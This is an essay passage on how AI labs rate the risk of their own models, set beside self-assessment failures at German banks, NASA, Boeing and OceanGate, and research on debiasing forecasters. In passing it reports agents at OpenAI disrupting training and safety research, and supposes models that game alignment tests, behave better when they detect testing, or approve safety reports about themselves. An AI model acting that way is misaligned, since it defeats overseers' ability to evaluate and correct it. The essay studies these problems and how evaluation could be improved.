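Events at OpenAI raise a different problem for Anthropic's list of eight routes, which is that the next failure will probably be one that nobody listed. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental. The agents disrupted the company's training process, and with it some safety research, while pursuing other goals. Nate Soares makes a similar point about Anthropic's definition of misalignment, arguing that a model could carelessly launch many other agents, or train a new model badly, and so create a dangerous situation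 without having been misaligned at the start. Mowshowitz argues that a list of routes would be a convincing test only if Anthropic had not had those routes in mind when it designed its safeguards.

### Unreasonable confidence, or better than nothing

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades. In their 2025 book, they argue that AI developers are more confident than anyone could reasonably be. Developers train their models rather than design them part by part, so they cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. They can also test a model only while it is too weak to overpower them, and its good behaviour then is little guide to what a stronger model will do once it could overpower them.

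This objection is stronger against a forecast about superhuman AI than against Anthropic's rating, which covers only models that existed in July 2026. One can accept everything MIRI says about future systems and still agree with METR that those models were too limited to pose a high risk. But the objection does apply to Anthropic's reasoning from earlier models to later ones. Anthropic concedes that this reasoning can fail without warning when it lists, as its second limitation, that models might change suddenly with scale.

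The usual reply is that a rough estimate is better than none. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld. The LessWrong guide calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but welcomes Anthropic's attempt to formalise them.

The reply is convincing about the argument but much less so about the label. Because Anthropic published its claims, critics could see that the total depended on covert capabilities and that one component already ruled out "very low". They could not have learned this from the word "low" alone, which could do harm if a board or a legislator took it for a measurement. A rough estimate is useful when it comes with a range and an explanation of what would change it, and Anthropic provides more of the explanation than of the range.

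Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole industry is at too early a stage for outsiders to verify its safety claims, which are mostly too general to prove or disprove. For example, companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She adds that no company's public claims adequately cover the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants companies to share much more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail for competitors to copy a method and for independent scientists to reach their own conclusions.

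Anthropic also falls short by that standard, although it publishes an overall rating and the steps that lead to it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case was just as open about its reasoning but addressed only scheming. OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a threshold, which is a different question, since a model can be below a threshold for biological weapons and still be hard to control. Musk has said xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, which Mowshowitz calls crazy if true.

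Even if every company published a rating, "low" at one might mean "moderate" at another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt at a common assessment. With the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside the four companies would start operating without authorisation. Because one assessor examined the same risk over the same month, differences between the companies are less likely to come from how each words its ratings.

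## How self-assessed risk has compared with outcomes in other industries

Even if every AI lab rated its risk on the same scale, nobody could yet check the ratings against catastrophes, because none have happened. Banks, aircraft makers and space agencies have also judged the dangers of their own work, and some of their judgements can be clearly compared with what happened. Where an estimate proved too low, the record sometimes shows whether the people who made it were sincerely optimistic, stood to gain from a low figure, or did not know enough.

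### How banks set their own capital

A bank funds its loans partly with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks often want to hold less capital than regulators think safe. Basel I, the first international standard, required a bank to hold €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company without collateral, however sound the company was.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own risk models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a risk weight:

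capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

If a bank estimates a borrower's chance of default at 0.38%, the risk weight is 65% and the bank needs about €5.20 of capital per €100 lent. At 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the bank needs about €6.10, so a slightly lower estimate saves a noticeable amount of capital. One borrower's outcome could not show that the lower estimate was wrong, because the borrower would almost certainly repay at either probability.

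Supervisors had to approve each of a bank's models. The bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

### Forty-five German banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank used its own risk estimates to set capital for some loans and the fixed rule for others. It reported risk estimates for both groups. If its staff were simply too optimistic about borrowers, both sets of estimates should have been too low.

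Between 2008 and 2012, the banks underestimated defaults only on loans where the capital they had to hold depended on their estimates. They predicted that 1.8% of these loans would default within a year, and 2.6% did. For the other loans, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The estimates for the first group were too low in every year, through a downturn and a recovery, so an unexpected recession cannot explain the gap.

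The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate determined how much capital it had to hold for the loan. A company's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it, but the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the capital requirement.

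The table divides the loans into four equal groups. The loans that banks rated safest had the largest proportional errors in their risk estimates. The capital formula is steepest for these loans, so slightly lowering the estimate saves the most capital.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults compared with estimate | Capital per €100 using the estimate | Capital per €100 using actual defaults |
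|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Nearly 10 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if the formula had used actual default rates.

Banks with the least capital to spare understated the risk of their loans most. In the quarter of loans that came from the best-capitalised banks, the estimates were instead somewhat cautious. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower risk for the same company than banks with other large sources of income.

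### Whether the banks knew

The interest rates suggest that people at the banks knew some loans were riskier than the banks' models estimated. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans whose risk they understated and 7.9% on the others, although their own estimates implied that the first group was safer.

The errors came mainly from new lending. Estimates understated actual defaults more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so nobody seems to have gone back and lowered them. The risk of a new loan could be understated if, for instance, a loan officer hears that a client's managers are quarrelling and charges a higher rate without entering the news in the model. Behn and colleagues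 say they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud.

They also consider a more innocent explanation. A company that asks several banks for a loan may end up with the one whose model rates it most favourably, so a bank's new customers would be riskier than its model predicts even if the model is right on average. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, except that the borrower makes the choice. It may explain some of the gap, but a bank that was honestly mistaken about a borrower's safety would have little reason to charge it more.

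Some banks had more freedom than others because they also estimated how much they would lose in a default, but their capital requirements matched their actual losses less well. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting models they knew to be wrong. If that were the reason, the banks with more freedom should have had the closer match.

The German evidence therefore points to incentives more than to optimism or ignorance. The models that underestimated the overall level of risk were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by how likely they were to default.

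### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar link with capital in the United States. They used large loans shared by several banks to compare different banks' estimates of the same borrower's default risk at the same time. They measured how far each of fifteen banks' estimates, reported between 2010 and 2013, was from the middle estimate for that loan.

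Some banks' risk estimates were consistently low and others' were consistently high. On average, the lowest bank was 0.32 percentage points below the middle estimate and the highest was 0.47 points above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, by about 0.07 points for each percentage point of difference in their capital ratios. Over whole portfolios, the difference in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third.

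Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time and found that a bank's risk estimates tended to fall relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio fell. This can't be explained by a lasting difference in temperament, with bolder bankers both holding less capital and honestly seeing less risk. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement. The estimates of poorly capitalised banks also did less to explain the interest rates they charged, which suggests those banks may have left out information that they used when setting rates.

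The American study did not include data on defaults, so it shows that banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates than their peers, but not whose estimates were accurate. The German study found the problem was worst among the safest loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, while the American study found it was worst among riskier loans, where a bank has to cut the estimate further to save the same amount. Both papers present their results as evidence that incentives influenced the estimates. The difference may come partly from measuring errors as ratios in one study and as percentage points in the other, but if incentives could explain either pattern, each result is weaker evidence for that explanation.

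The two studies show that an organisation whose risk estimates are decent when little depends on them can produce poor ones when a low figure saves it money, even with a supervisor checking the models. At an AI lab, the equivalent of scarce capital might be a launch that a higher risk rating would delay. Neither study examined who ran the banks, so they don't show whether founders or confident chief executives made the problem worse.

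### The Space Shuttle

NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly three centuries and expect to lose only one.

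The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two flights, Challenger and Columbia, ended in disaster. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million. Since the Challenger accident may have influenced the engineers when they spoke to Feynman, a fairer test uses only the 110 flights that followed it, one of which was lost. That outcome is still more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. NASA changed the Shuttle after 1986, so the risk was not constant, but no plausible adjustment for this makes the managers' estimate fit the record. A few failures can settle a dispute between estimates this far apart, but rarely one between estimates of 1% and 5%.

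Data on earlier rockets was available beforehand. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that a rate below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that with people on board "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

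Managers also took past survival as proof of safety, as people did with the Nimrod. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared them to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, which leaves the bridge with no safety factor even though it is still standing.

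Engineers also disagreed with each other about the risk. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer of the main engines, put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Main engine failure didn't cause either Shuttle loss, so the consultant may have been too pessimistic.

Feynman offered two possible explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to keep government money coming, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their engineers. NASA as a whole was not ignorant of the risk, since its engineers had a better estimate, but the record doesn't show whether the managers were overly optimistic or responding to incentives.

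### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported that the FAA had received information about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, in fragments and through separate groups, which made it hard for anyone there to see how important the system was. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the aircraft's two fatal crashes on faulty technical assumptions, pressure to compete with Airbus, and weak oversight.

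Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its assumption, though the FAA largely did not know of it. Optimism may explain why engineers trusted the four-second figure, but the company also had a well-documented commercial incentive not to question it. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

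The regulator's judgement was not much better. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

### The Titan submersible

The Titan submersible is the only one of these cases in which a founder dominated the decisions. Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, was on board when it imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023, killing all five people inside.

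Submersible builders can ask a classification society, an independent body that sets technical standards, to check a design. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, Rush declined to do this, claiming that such societies impeded innovation, and had chosen a carbon-fibre hull for which no certification standard existed. A former director of engineering compared the hull's development to a "high-school science project". The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan* (2025) reports that the vessel had not been registered, certified, inspected or classed, and that Rush had presented it as indestructible.

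The official investigation called the deaths preventable. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes, and a toxic workplace culture among the other causes. Titan's monitoring system recorded data during the 2022 expedition that should have led to an investigation of the hull, but OceanGate did not act on the data or store the vessel properly before the next season. Rush had also received repeated warnings, according to Deliso's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (2025).

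Rush risked his life in Titan, which is better evidence that he sincerely believed in its hull than any unexercised stock option. He also had an incentive to avoid outside certification, which would have taken time and might have ended the business. Ignorance played a part too. The National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate had tested Titan too little and did not know how durable it was, according to AP's *Faulty engineering led to implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025). But much of that ignorance probably came from Rush's confidence in the hull, which gave him little reason to pay for more tests.

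The board concluded that existing regulations and voluntary guidance had "enabled OceanGate's operation of the Titan in an unsafe manner", as quoted in The Maritime Executive.

### Self-assessment that worked tolerably

The German banks are one of the better examples of accurate self-assessment. Their default estimates for loans still under the fixed rule were close to actual defaults in 2008 and slightly too cautious afterwards. The banks gave these estimates to a supervisor who was deciding whether to approve their models, so they had no immediate gain from a low figure and some reason to be accurate.

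Feynman harshly criticized the Shuttle's boosters but judged the checking of its software to be of the highest quality. The developers tested each new line of code, then each section, then the whole program. A separate group then looked for faults as if it were a customer. If that group found an error, everyone treated it as serious and traced how it had arisen. The group had found errors only about six times, and no Shuttle was ever lost to a software fault.

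All this took place inside the Shuttle programme, so self-assessment can work. But the second group had the job of finding faults, and the programme judged the software's safety only by its results in that group's tests. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because the software had done so well.

### What inquiries into failures leave out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites the record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries as a reason to distrust the practice in AI. Famous disasters are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem, because governments hold long inquiries into vehicles that crash but seldom into those that return safely.

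Suppose managers overrule engineers' objections in 90% of risky projects, whether or not an accident follows. Inquiries would then find ignored warnings before 90% of accidents, and readers would conclude that ignoring warnings causes accidents, even though in this example it has no effect. To learn whether it has an effect in real projects, someone has to also count the ignored warnings in projects that went well. Nobody has done this for founders who refuse outside certification, and some of them may have built sound machines.

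The Challenger's main engines had worked perfectly on its last flight, so Feynman examined them to find out whether the carelessness was confined to the booster rockets, the part that failed. He found it in the engines too. Engineers had found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA had set the permitted running time at 1,375 seconds. It had also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades. Feynman found no similar lowering of standards in the software, so we can learn more about NASA by comparing these parts than by looking at the boosters alone.

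The bank studies avoid the problem almost entirely because they include the loans that borrowers repaid. They therefore deserve more weight than the three disasters, even though a crash resembles an AI catastrophe much more than a bad loan does.

### How AI differs

The German data contain about 238,000 yearly loan records for which the capital requirement depended on the bank's own risk estimate, and about 6,200 defaults. A much smaller sample would not have revealed the error. In a sample of 100 loans, the banks' estimates implied about two defaults and the true rate about three, a difference that chance could easily produce. AI labs have few incidents to count, and these differ too much to pool.

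AI systems also change faster than evidence about them can build up. A German bank needed three years of experience with a risk model before using it to set capital, and the Shuttle's computers had kept the same hardware for about fifteen years. An AI lab may replace its best model several times in one year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it.

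Finally, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, whereas a rubber seal behaves the same way on a test stand as in a launch under the same conditions. NASA's managers explained away the worrying results they had, but the managers of an AI lab could read every result carefully and still see nothing wrong.

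## Whether debiasing works

The easiest remedy for overconfident safety claims would be to debias the people who write and sign them, that is, to make their judgements less biased or better calibrated. Psychologists have worked on debiasing for about fifty years, and the gains have usually been small.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 41 studies of students. Training reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Every trial in the review had an unclear or high risk of bias in its design, and whether the gains carry over to decisions outside the classroom is uncertain. According to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article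 on the findings, overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias hardly changed.

### Practice with feedback

In calibration training, people answer questions, say how sure they are, and then see how often they were right. It mainly targets overprecision.

The case for feedback rests partly on comparing professions. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team, contrasts American weather forecasters with nine doctors who diagnosed pneumonia. It rained 80% of the time when the forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, but the doctors were right about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure of pneumonia. The guide attributes this to forecasters learning within hours whether they were right, while doctors may wait much longer. The doctors may also have erred towards diagnosing pneumonia because missing a case is worse than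 a false alarm.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They also judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Averaged over both tasks, they were overconfident by 21 percentage points before the course and by 1 point after it.

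That apparently near-perfect calibration is the average of two opposite errors. The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved after it, but still contained the right figure less than 80% of the time. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts had been underconfident, and the course made this worse. It seems to have taught them to be less confident in general, rather than to recognise when they were likely to be right. The study had no control group. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so the results provide little evidence of how long the change lasted.

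Other trials of feedback had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students predict American football results for 11 weeks, and found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found no improvement, even when people saw a score after every answer. The finance chiefs in the Duke survey barely improved despite years of feedback on their stock market forecasts.

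### An hour of training for forecasters

The longest trials come from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, gave some of its forecasters, chosen at random, up to an hour of training. They learned to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use simple statistical models and watch for common biases.

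Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the training halved overconfidence over the following year. But the forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points overall, and by 1 point when they had both training and a team. They also had clear questions and regular feedback, which a lab's assessors mostly lack. Earlier courses with many hours of practice had helped too, but their effects faded and carried over poorly to other tasks.

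Trained forecasters were also more accurate. The tournament measured this with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

score = 2 × (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Training improved scores by 6% to 12% in each of the four years.

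Critics later questioned that gain. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have picked easy questions or waited until the answer was nearly known. When Hauenstein and colleagues adjusted for these choices, much of the benefit disappeared, and in some analyses training appeared to do harm. In the Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, the tournament researchers reply that choosing questions and timing well is part of a forecaster's skill. That is a fair defence of the tournament, but it is less relevant to a lab, whose assessors have to judge a particular model before its release date and would not benefit from training that mainly taught people to choose easier questions.

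### Games about bias

Other training targets confirmation bias, which can make an author too sure of a safety case. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had volunteers either play a detective game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The game led players into biased judgements, gave them feedback on how biased they had been, and let them practise. It also targeted the bias blind spot, a kind of overplacement in which people believe they are less biased than their peers.

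Players' bias scores fell by 46% immediately and were still 35% lower two months later. The video reduced bias by about 20% at both points. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Straight after training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising biases in examples, but were more biased themselves. Lab staff who are given a lecture on overconfidence may likewise be able to define it but remain overconfident.

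The best field test used the same game. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, followed 290 graduate business students in Paris. In an exercise modelled on the decision to launch the Challenger, done in one of their ordinary classes, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. They could see that the engine was almost certain to fail only by comparing two charts, one of races with failures and one of races without. Nobody told them that the exercise was connected to the game.

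Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Training therefore prevented about one bad decision for every seven or eight students, and most trained students still chose to race. The benefit was not significantly smaller for students trained six or seven weeks earlier than for those trained 11 days earlier.

The students chose their own training dates, so more careful students might have signed up earlier. To check this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within three days before or after the exercise, and found a larger gap, 48.0% against 72.7%. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation. But the exercise was still a classroom case, with no real engine, job or share price at stake.

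### Arguing against oneself

One method that needs no course is to "consider the opposite", in which people write down why their answer might be wrong before making a decision. In a 1980 experiment, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people two-choice general knowledge questions. Giving a reason against their chosen answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but giving a reason for it did not. The effect was modest, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted or changed real decisions. Kelly and Mandel note that similar prompts to consider alternatives to one's best guess have had little support in later tests.

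The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The technique targets overestimation. In 2010, Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or did none of these. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most.

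Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Kelly and Mandel, whose course included a premortem, similarly say that thinking of reasons why an estimate is wrong could lower confidence that was already accurate or too low. A lab could test this by giving teams twenty safety cases, ten with a serious flaw planted in them. If premortems reduce confidence in the sound cases as much as in the flawed ones, they don't help teams tell the two apart.

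A premortem could still be useful because it produces a list of possible failures. A team that imagines its bioweapon filter has failed might ask which conversations never reached the filter, and then check. It would help less with a problem like the one in DeepMind's safety case, where the researchers had already listed half of the reviewers' doubts but had not resolved them.

### Looking at comparable cases

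Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the current one. The typical result can correct overestimation, and the full spread of results can correct overprecision. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg applied the method to transport and found that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than forecast, and roads about 20% more. He calculated that a British rail planner should add 57% to the initial estimate to have only a 20% chance of running over budget.

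An early case was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added a margin, for a total of about £320 million. The corrected forecast, based on Flyvbjerg's figures, was £400 million. The city eventually built a line to a different plan for £776 million, so the comparison is loose, but even the corrected forecast was probably not too high.

These figures come from records of past projects, not from randomised trials. The tournament adds some support. In its fourth year, trained forecasters marked which techniques they used for each forecast, and the forecasts based on comparable cases were more accurate than the rest. This does not prove that the technique improved accuracy, because forecasters may have used it mostly on questions that had good comparisons.

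### Full ranges and averages

Another way to reduce overprecision is to make people consider every possible result. The questioner divides the whole scale into intervals and asks for the probability of each, instead of asking for a low and a high figure. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found in three experiments, published in 2010, that this reduced overprecision and that people gave better ranges when they returned to the usual format soon afterwards. Krueger and Heck report in *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of Moore's book on the subject, that training people to draw charts of these probabilities also helps.

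The managers in Barrero's survey were overprecise even though they gave probabilities for five possible outcomes, perhaps because they chose the outcomes themselves and could leave out any that seemed too unlikely. If a lab uses this method, someone other than the forecaster should choose the outcomes and include disastrous ones.

Averaging several people's estimates reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose ten assessors' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points around the true figure. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same test results, the average has a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes, so it cannot correct the shared optimism of employees who joined a company because they thought its project was safe.

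Averages can also understate a danger. Suppose two testers both start at a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and each finds an independent warning sign that raises her estimate to 30%. The average is 30%, but someone who knew both signs should put the chance at about 62%. The tournament team therefore moved its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, by an amount that depended on how much information the forecasters shared. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list this kind of combination as one of five reasons for the team's success. A lab with only a few assessors could collect their answers separately, let them share their evidence, and then ask again.

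### Having to explain oneself

Holding people to account for their judgements can reduce overconfidence, but the effect depends on the audience. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people examine their own thinking more critically if they know beforehand that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. This may make accountability less effective inside an AI lab, where staff usually know which answer would delay a launch.

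A ten-month trial in the forecasting tournament, published in 2017, randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Those who had to answer for their forecasts were more accurate than those who did not. Judging people on their results improved accuracy more than judging them on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but people judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Labs can't judge anyone on how well they predicted a catastrophe that has not happened, so for their most important estimates they can only judge people on their reasoning, which improved accuracy less in the trial.

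Accountability can also make people too cautious. Kelly and Mandel cite research in which intelligence analysts were most underconfident when they probably faced the most pressure to answer for their judgements. An analyst who expects blame for a missed threat, but none for a false alarm, has reason to hedge.

### Founders who test their ideas

The closest evidence on founders comes from Arnaldo Camuffo and his colleagues, who taught entrepreneurs to treat a business idea as a hypothesis. A founder might predict that at least six of twenty customers will pay in advance, ask them, and reconsider if only two do. This method addresses overestimation because she must define failure before she sees the result.

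Their first trial, published in 2020, followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. Two groups of founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market, but only one group learned to set up and test hypotheses. That group performed better and switched to a different idea more often. A larger study in 2024 combined four trials covering 759 firms, including the original 116. Founders taught to test hypotheses again performed better and were more likely to abandon an idea. They also tended to make a few major changes to their plans instead of none or many.

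The trials studied founders' real decisions about their own companies, so they are more relevant than any quiz. However, they did not measure calibration, and founders find out within weeks whether customers will buy. An AI lab can use the same method where it gets results as quickly. For example, before a test, it could publish the score that would make it treat the model as dangerous.

Founders may still ignore a bad result. Thomas Åstebro studied Canadian inventors who had paid for an expert assessment of their inventions. As Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, only five of the 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. About half of the inventors who received a hopeless grade gave up, but 47% continued and on average doubled their losses before stopping. Inventors who scored high on a test of optimism were especially likely to continue,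 even though they most needed the advice.

### A better staff survey

One staff survey can combine several of these methods. Suppose a lab wants to know whether, within three months, its model will be able to break into a realistic company network without human help. It asks ten employees for the probability, and they answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 43% and 45%.

Suppose ten of a lab's staff each put a model's chance of success below 50%, and their estimates average 20%. If the lowest option on the survey form is "below 50%", as it was in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, all ten will tick it. The lab can then truthfully report that nobody thought the model was likely to succeed. But if the lab adds safeguards whenever the chance is above 5%, the average estimate is four times that threshold.

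A better survey would work like this:

- The form describes the network, the tools and what counts as success, but does not mention what the lab expects or which answer would trigger safeguards.
- Before they answer, employees see how often earlier models did something within three months that staff had thought unlikely.
- They give any probability from 0% to 100%, including fractions of 1%, without seeing anyone else's answer.
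- They write down the best reason why they might be wrong, and may then give a second estimate. The lab keeps both.
- Someone with no stake in the launch follows up with everyone, whether their answers were high or low, and reports the original answers beside any changes.
- Three months later, the lab runs the test and scores each forecast.

The lab should not act on the average alone. If the three people who answered 40% or more are the ones who test hacking skills, they may know something the other seven don't.

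It takes many questions, rather than a single survey, to show whether the staff are well calibrated. Suppose employees give a 20% chance to each of 50 developments, and 15 happen instead of the expected ten. If the developments are independent and 20% was right, 15 or more would happen about 6% of the time. With 200 questions, 60 or more would happen less than one time in a thousand. In practice, one unexpectedly strong model could make many forecasts wrong at once, as one crash did for the finance chiefs, so the lab would need to ask about several models.

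The redesign is untested as a whole. It would make the staff's beliefs visible and remove some errors that the form causes, but it could not correct optimism that all the staff share.

### AI models as critics

A lab can also ask an AI model to criticise its report, as Anthropic did with Claude in August 2026. Some older evidence suggests that such criticism helps. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people checking summaries noticed about 50% more flaws when a model suggested criticisms. However, a summary can be checked against the original text, whereas nobody has a correct risk estimate to compare with a lab's.

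Labs could test how well a model critiques safety reports by planting errors in old ones and counting how many it finds and how many it reports that aren't there. They should not rely only on a model's review of a report about itself. A misaligned model would have a reason to approve a report that called it safe, and even a well-behaved one might miss the same problems as the company that trained it. A rival's model would be more independent, if the lab were willing to show it the evidence.

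### Rare events, new systems and incentives

Training on common events may not improve judgements about catastrophes, which provide almost no feedback. Skill at one kind of judgement often doesn't carry over to another. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge, according to research that Morewedge and colleagues cite. In Kelly and Mandel's study, analysts who improved more on one of two tasks did not tend to improve more on the other, although both were about city populations. Even if someone predicted last month's test scores well, a lab should therefore be cautious about trusting her estimate of catastrophic risk.

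Reference classes are harder to choose for a new system than for a railway. Even 30 releases without a catastrophe could not rule out a risk of nearly 10% per release, and they are even weaker evidence about a next model that is much more capable. A critic might instead compare that model with the first flights of new rockets, which often fail, and the lab would object that software is not a rocket. NASA's managers objected in a similar way when they rejected the record of uncrewed rockets. The lab could leave less room for bias by choosing several reference classes before calculating any of their failure rates, and then publishing all the results.

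Debiasing also does nothing to correct a safety claim that is wrong because of a poor test or a deliberate understatement of risk. The Behavioural Insights Team, which recommends calibration training, acknowledges that the training cannot fix bad data or badly designed incentives. The German banks could already estimate defaults fairly well on loans where a low estimate saved them no capital, so calibration training would probably not have corrected their estimates for the other loans. Even if an AI lab trained its assessors to make excellent forecasts, a chief executive who wanted to launch could still pick the most reassuring forecast.

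## What external review adds, and what limits it

Even well-trained assessors at a lab would be judging their own company's model. External reviewers do not work for the company, so they may notice errors that everyone inside shares. The value of their review depends mainly on how many wrong claims they catch.

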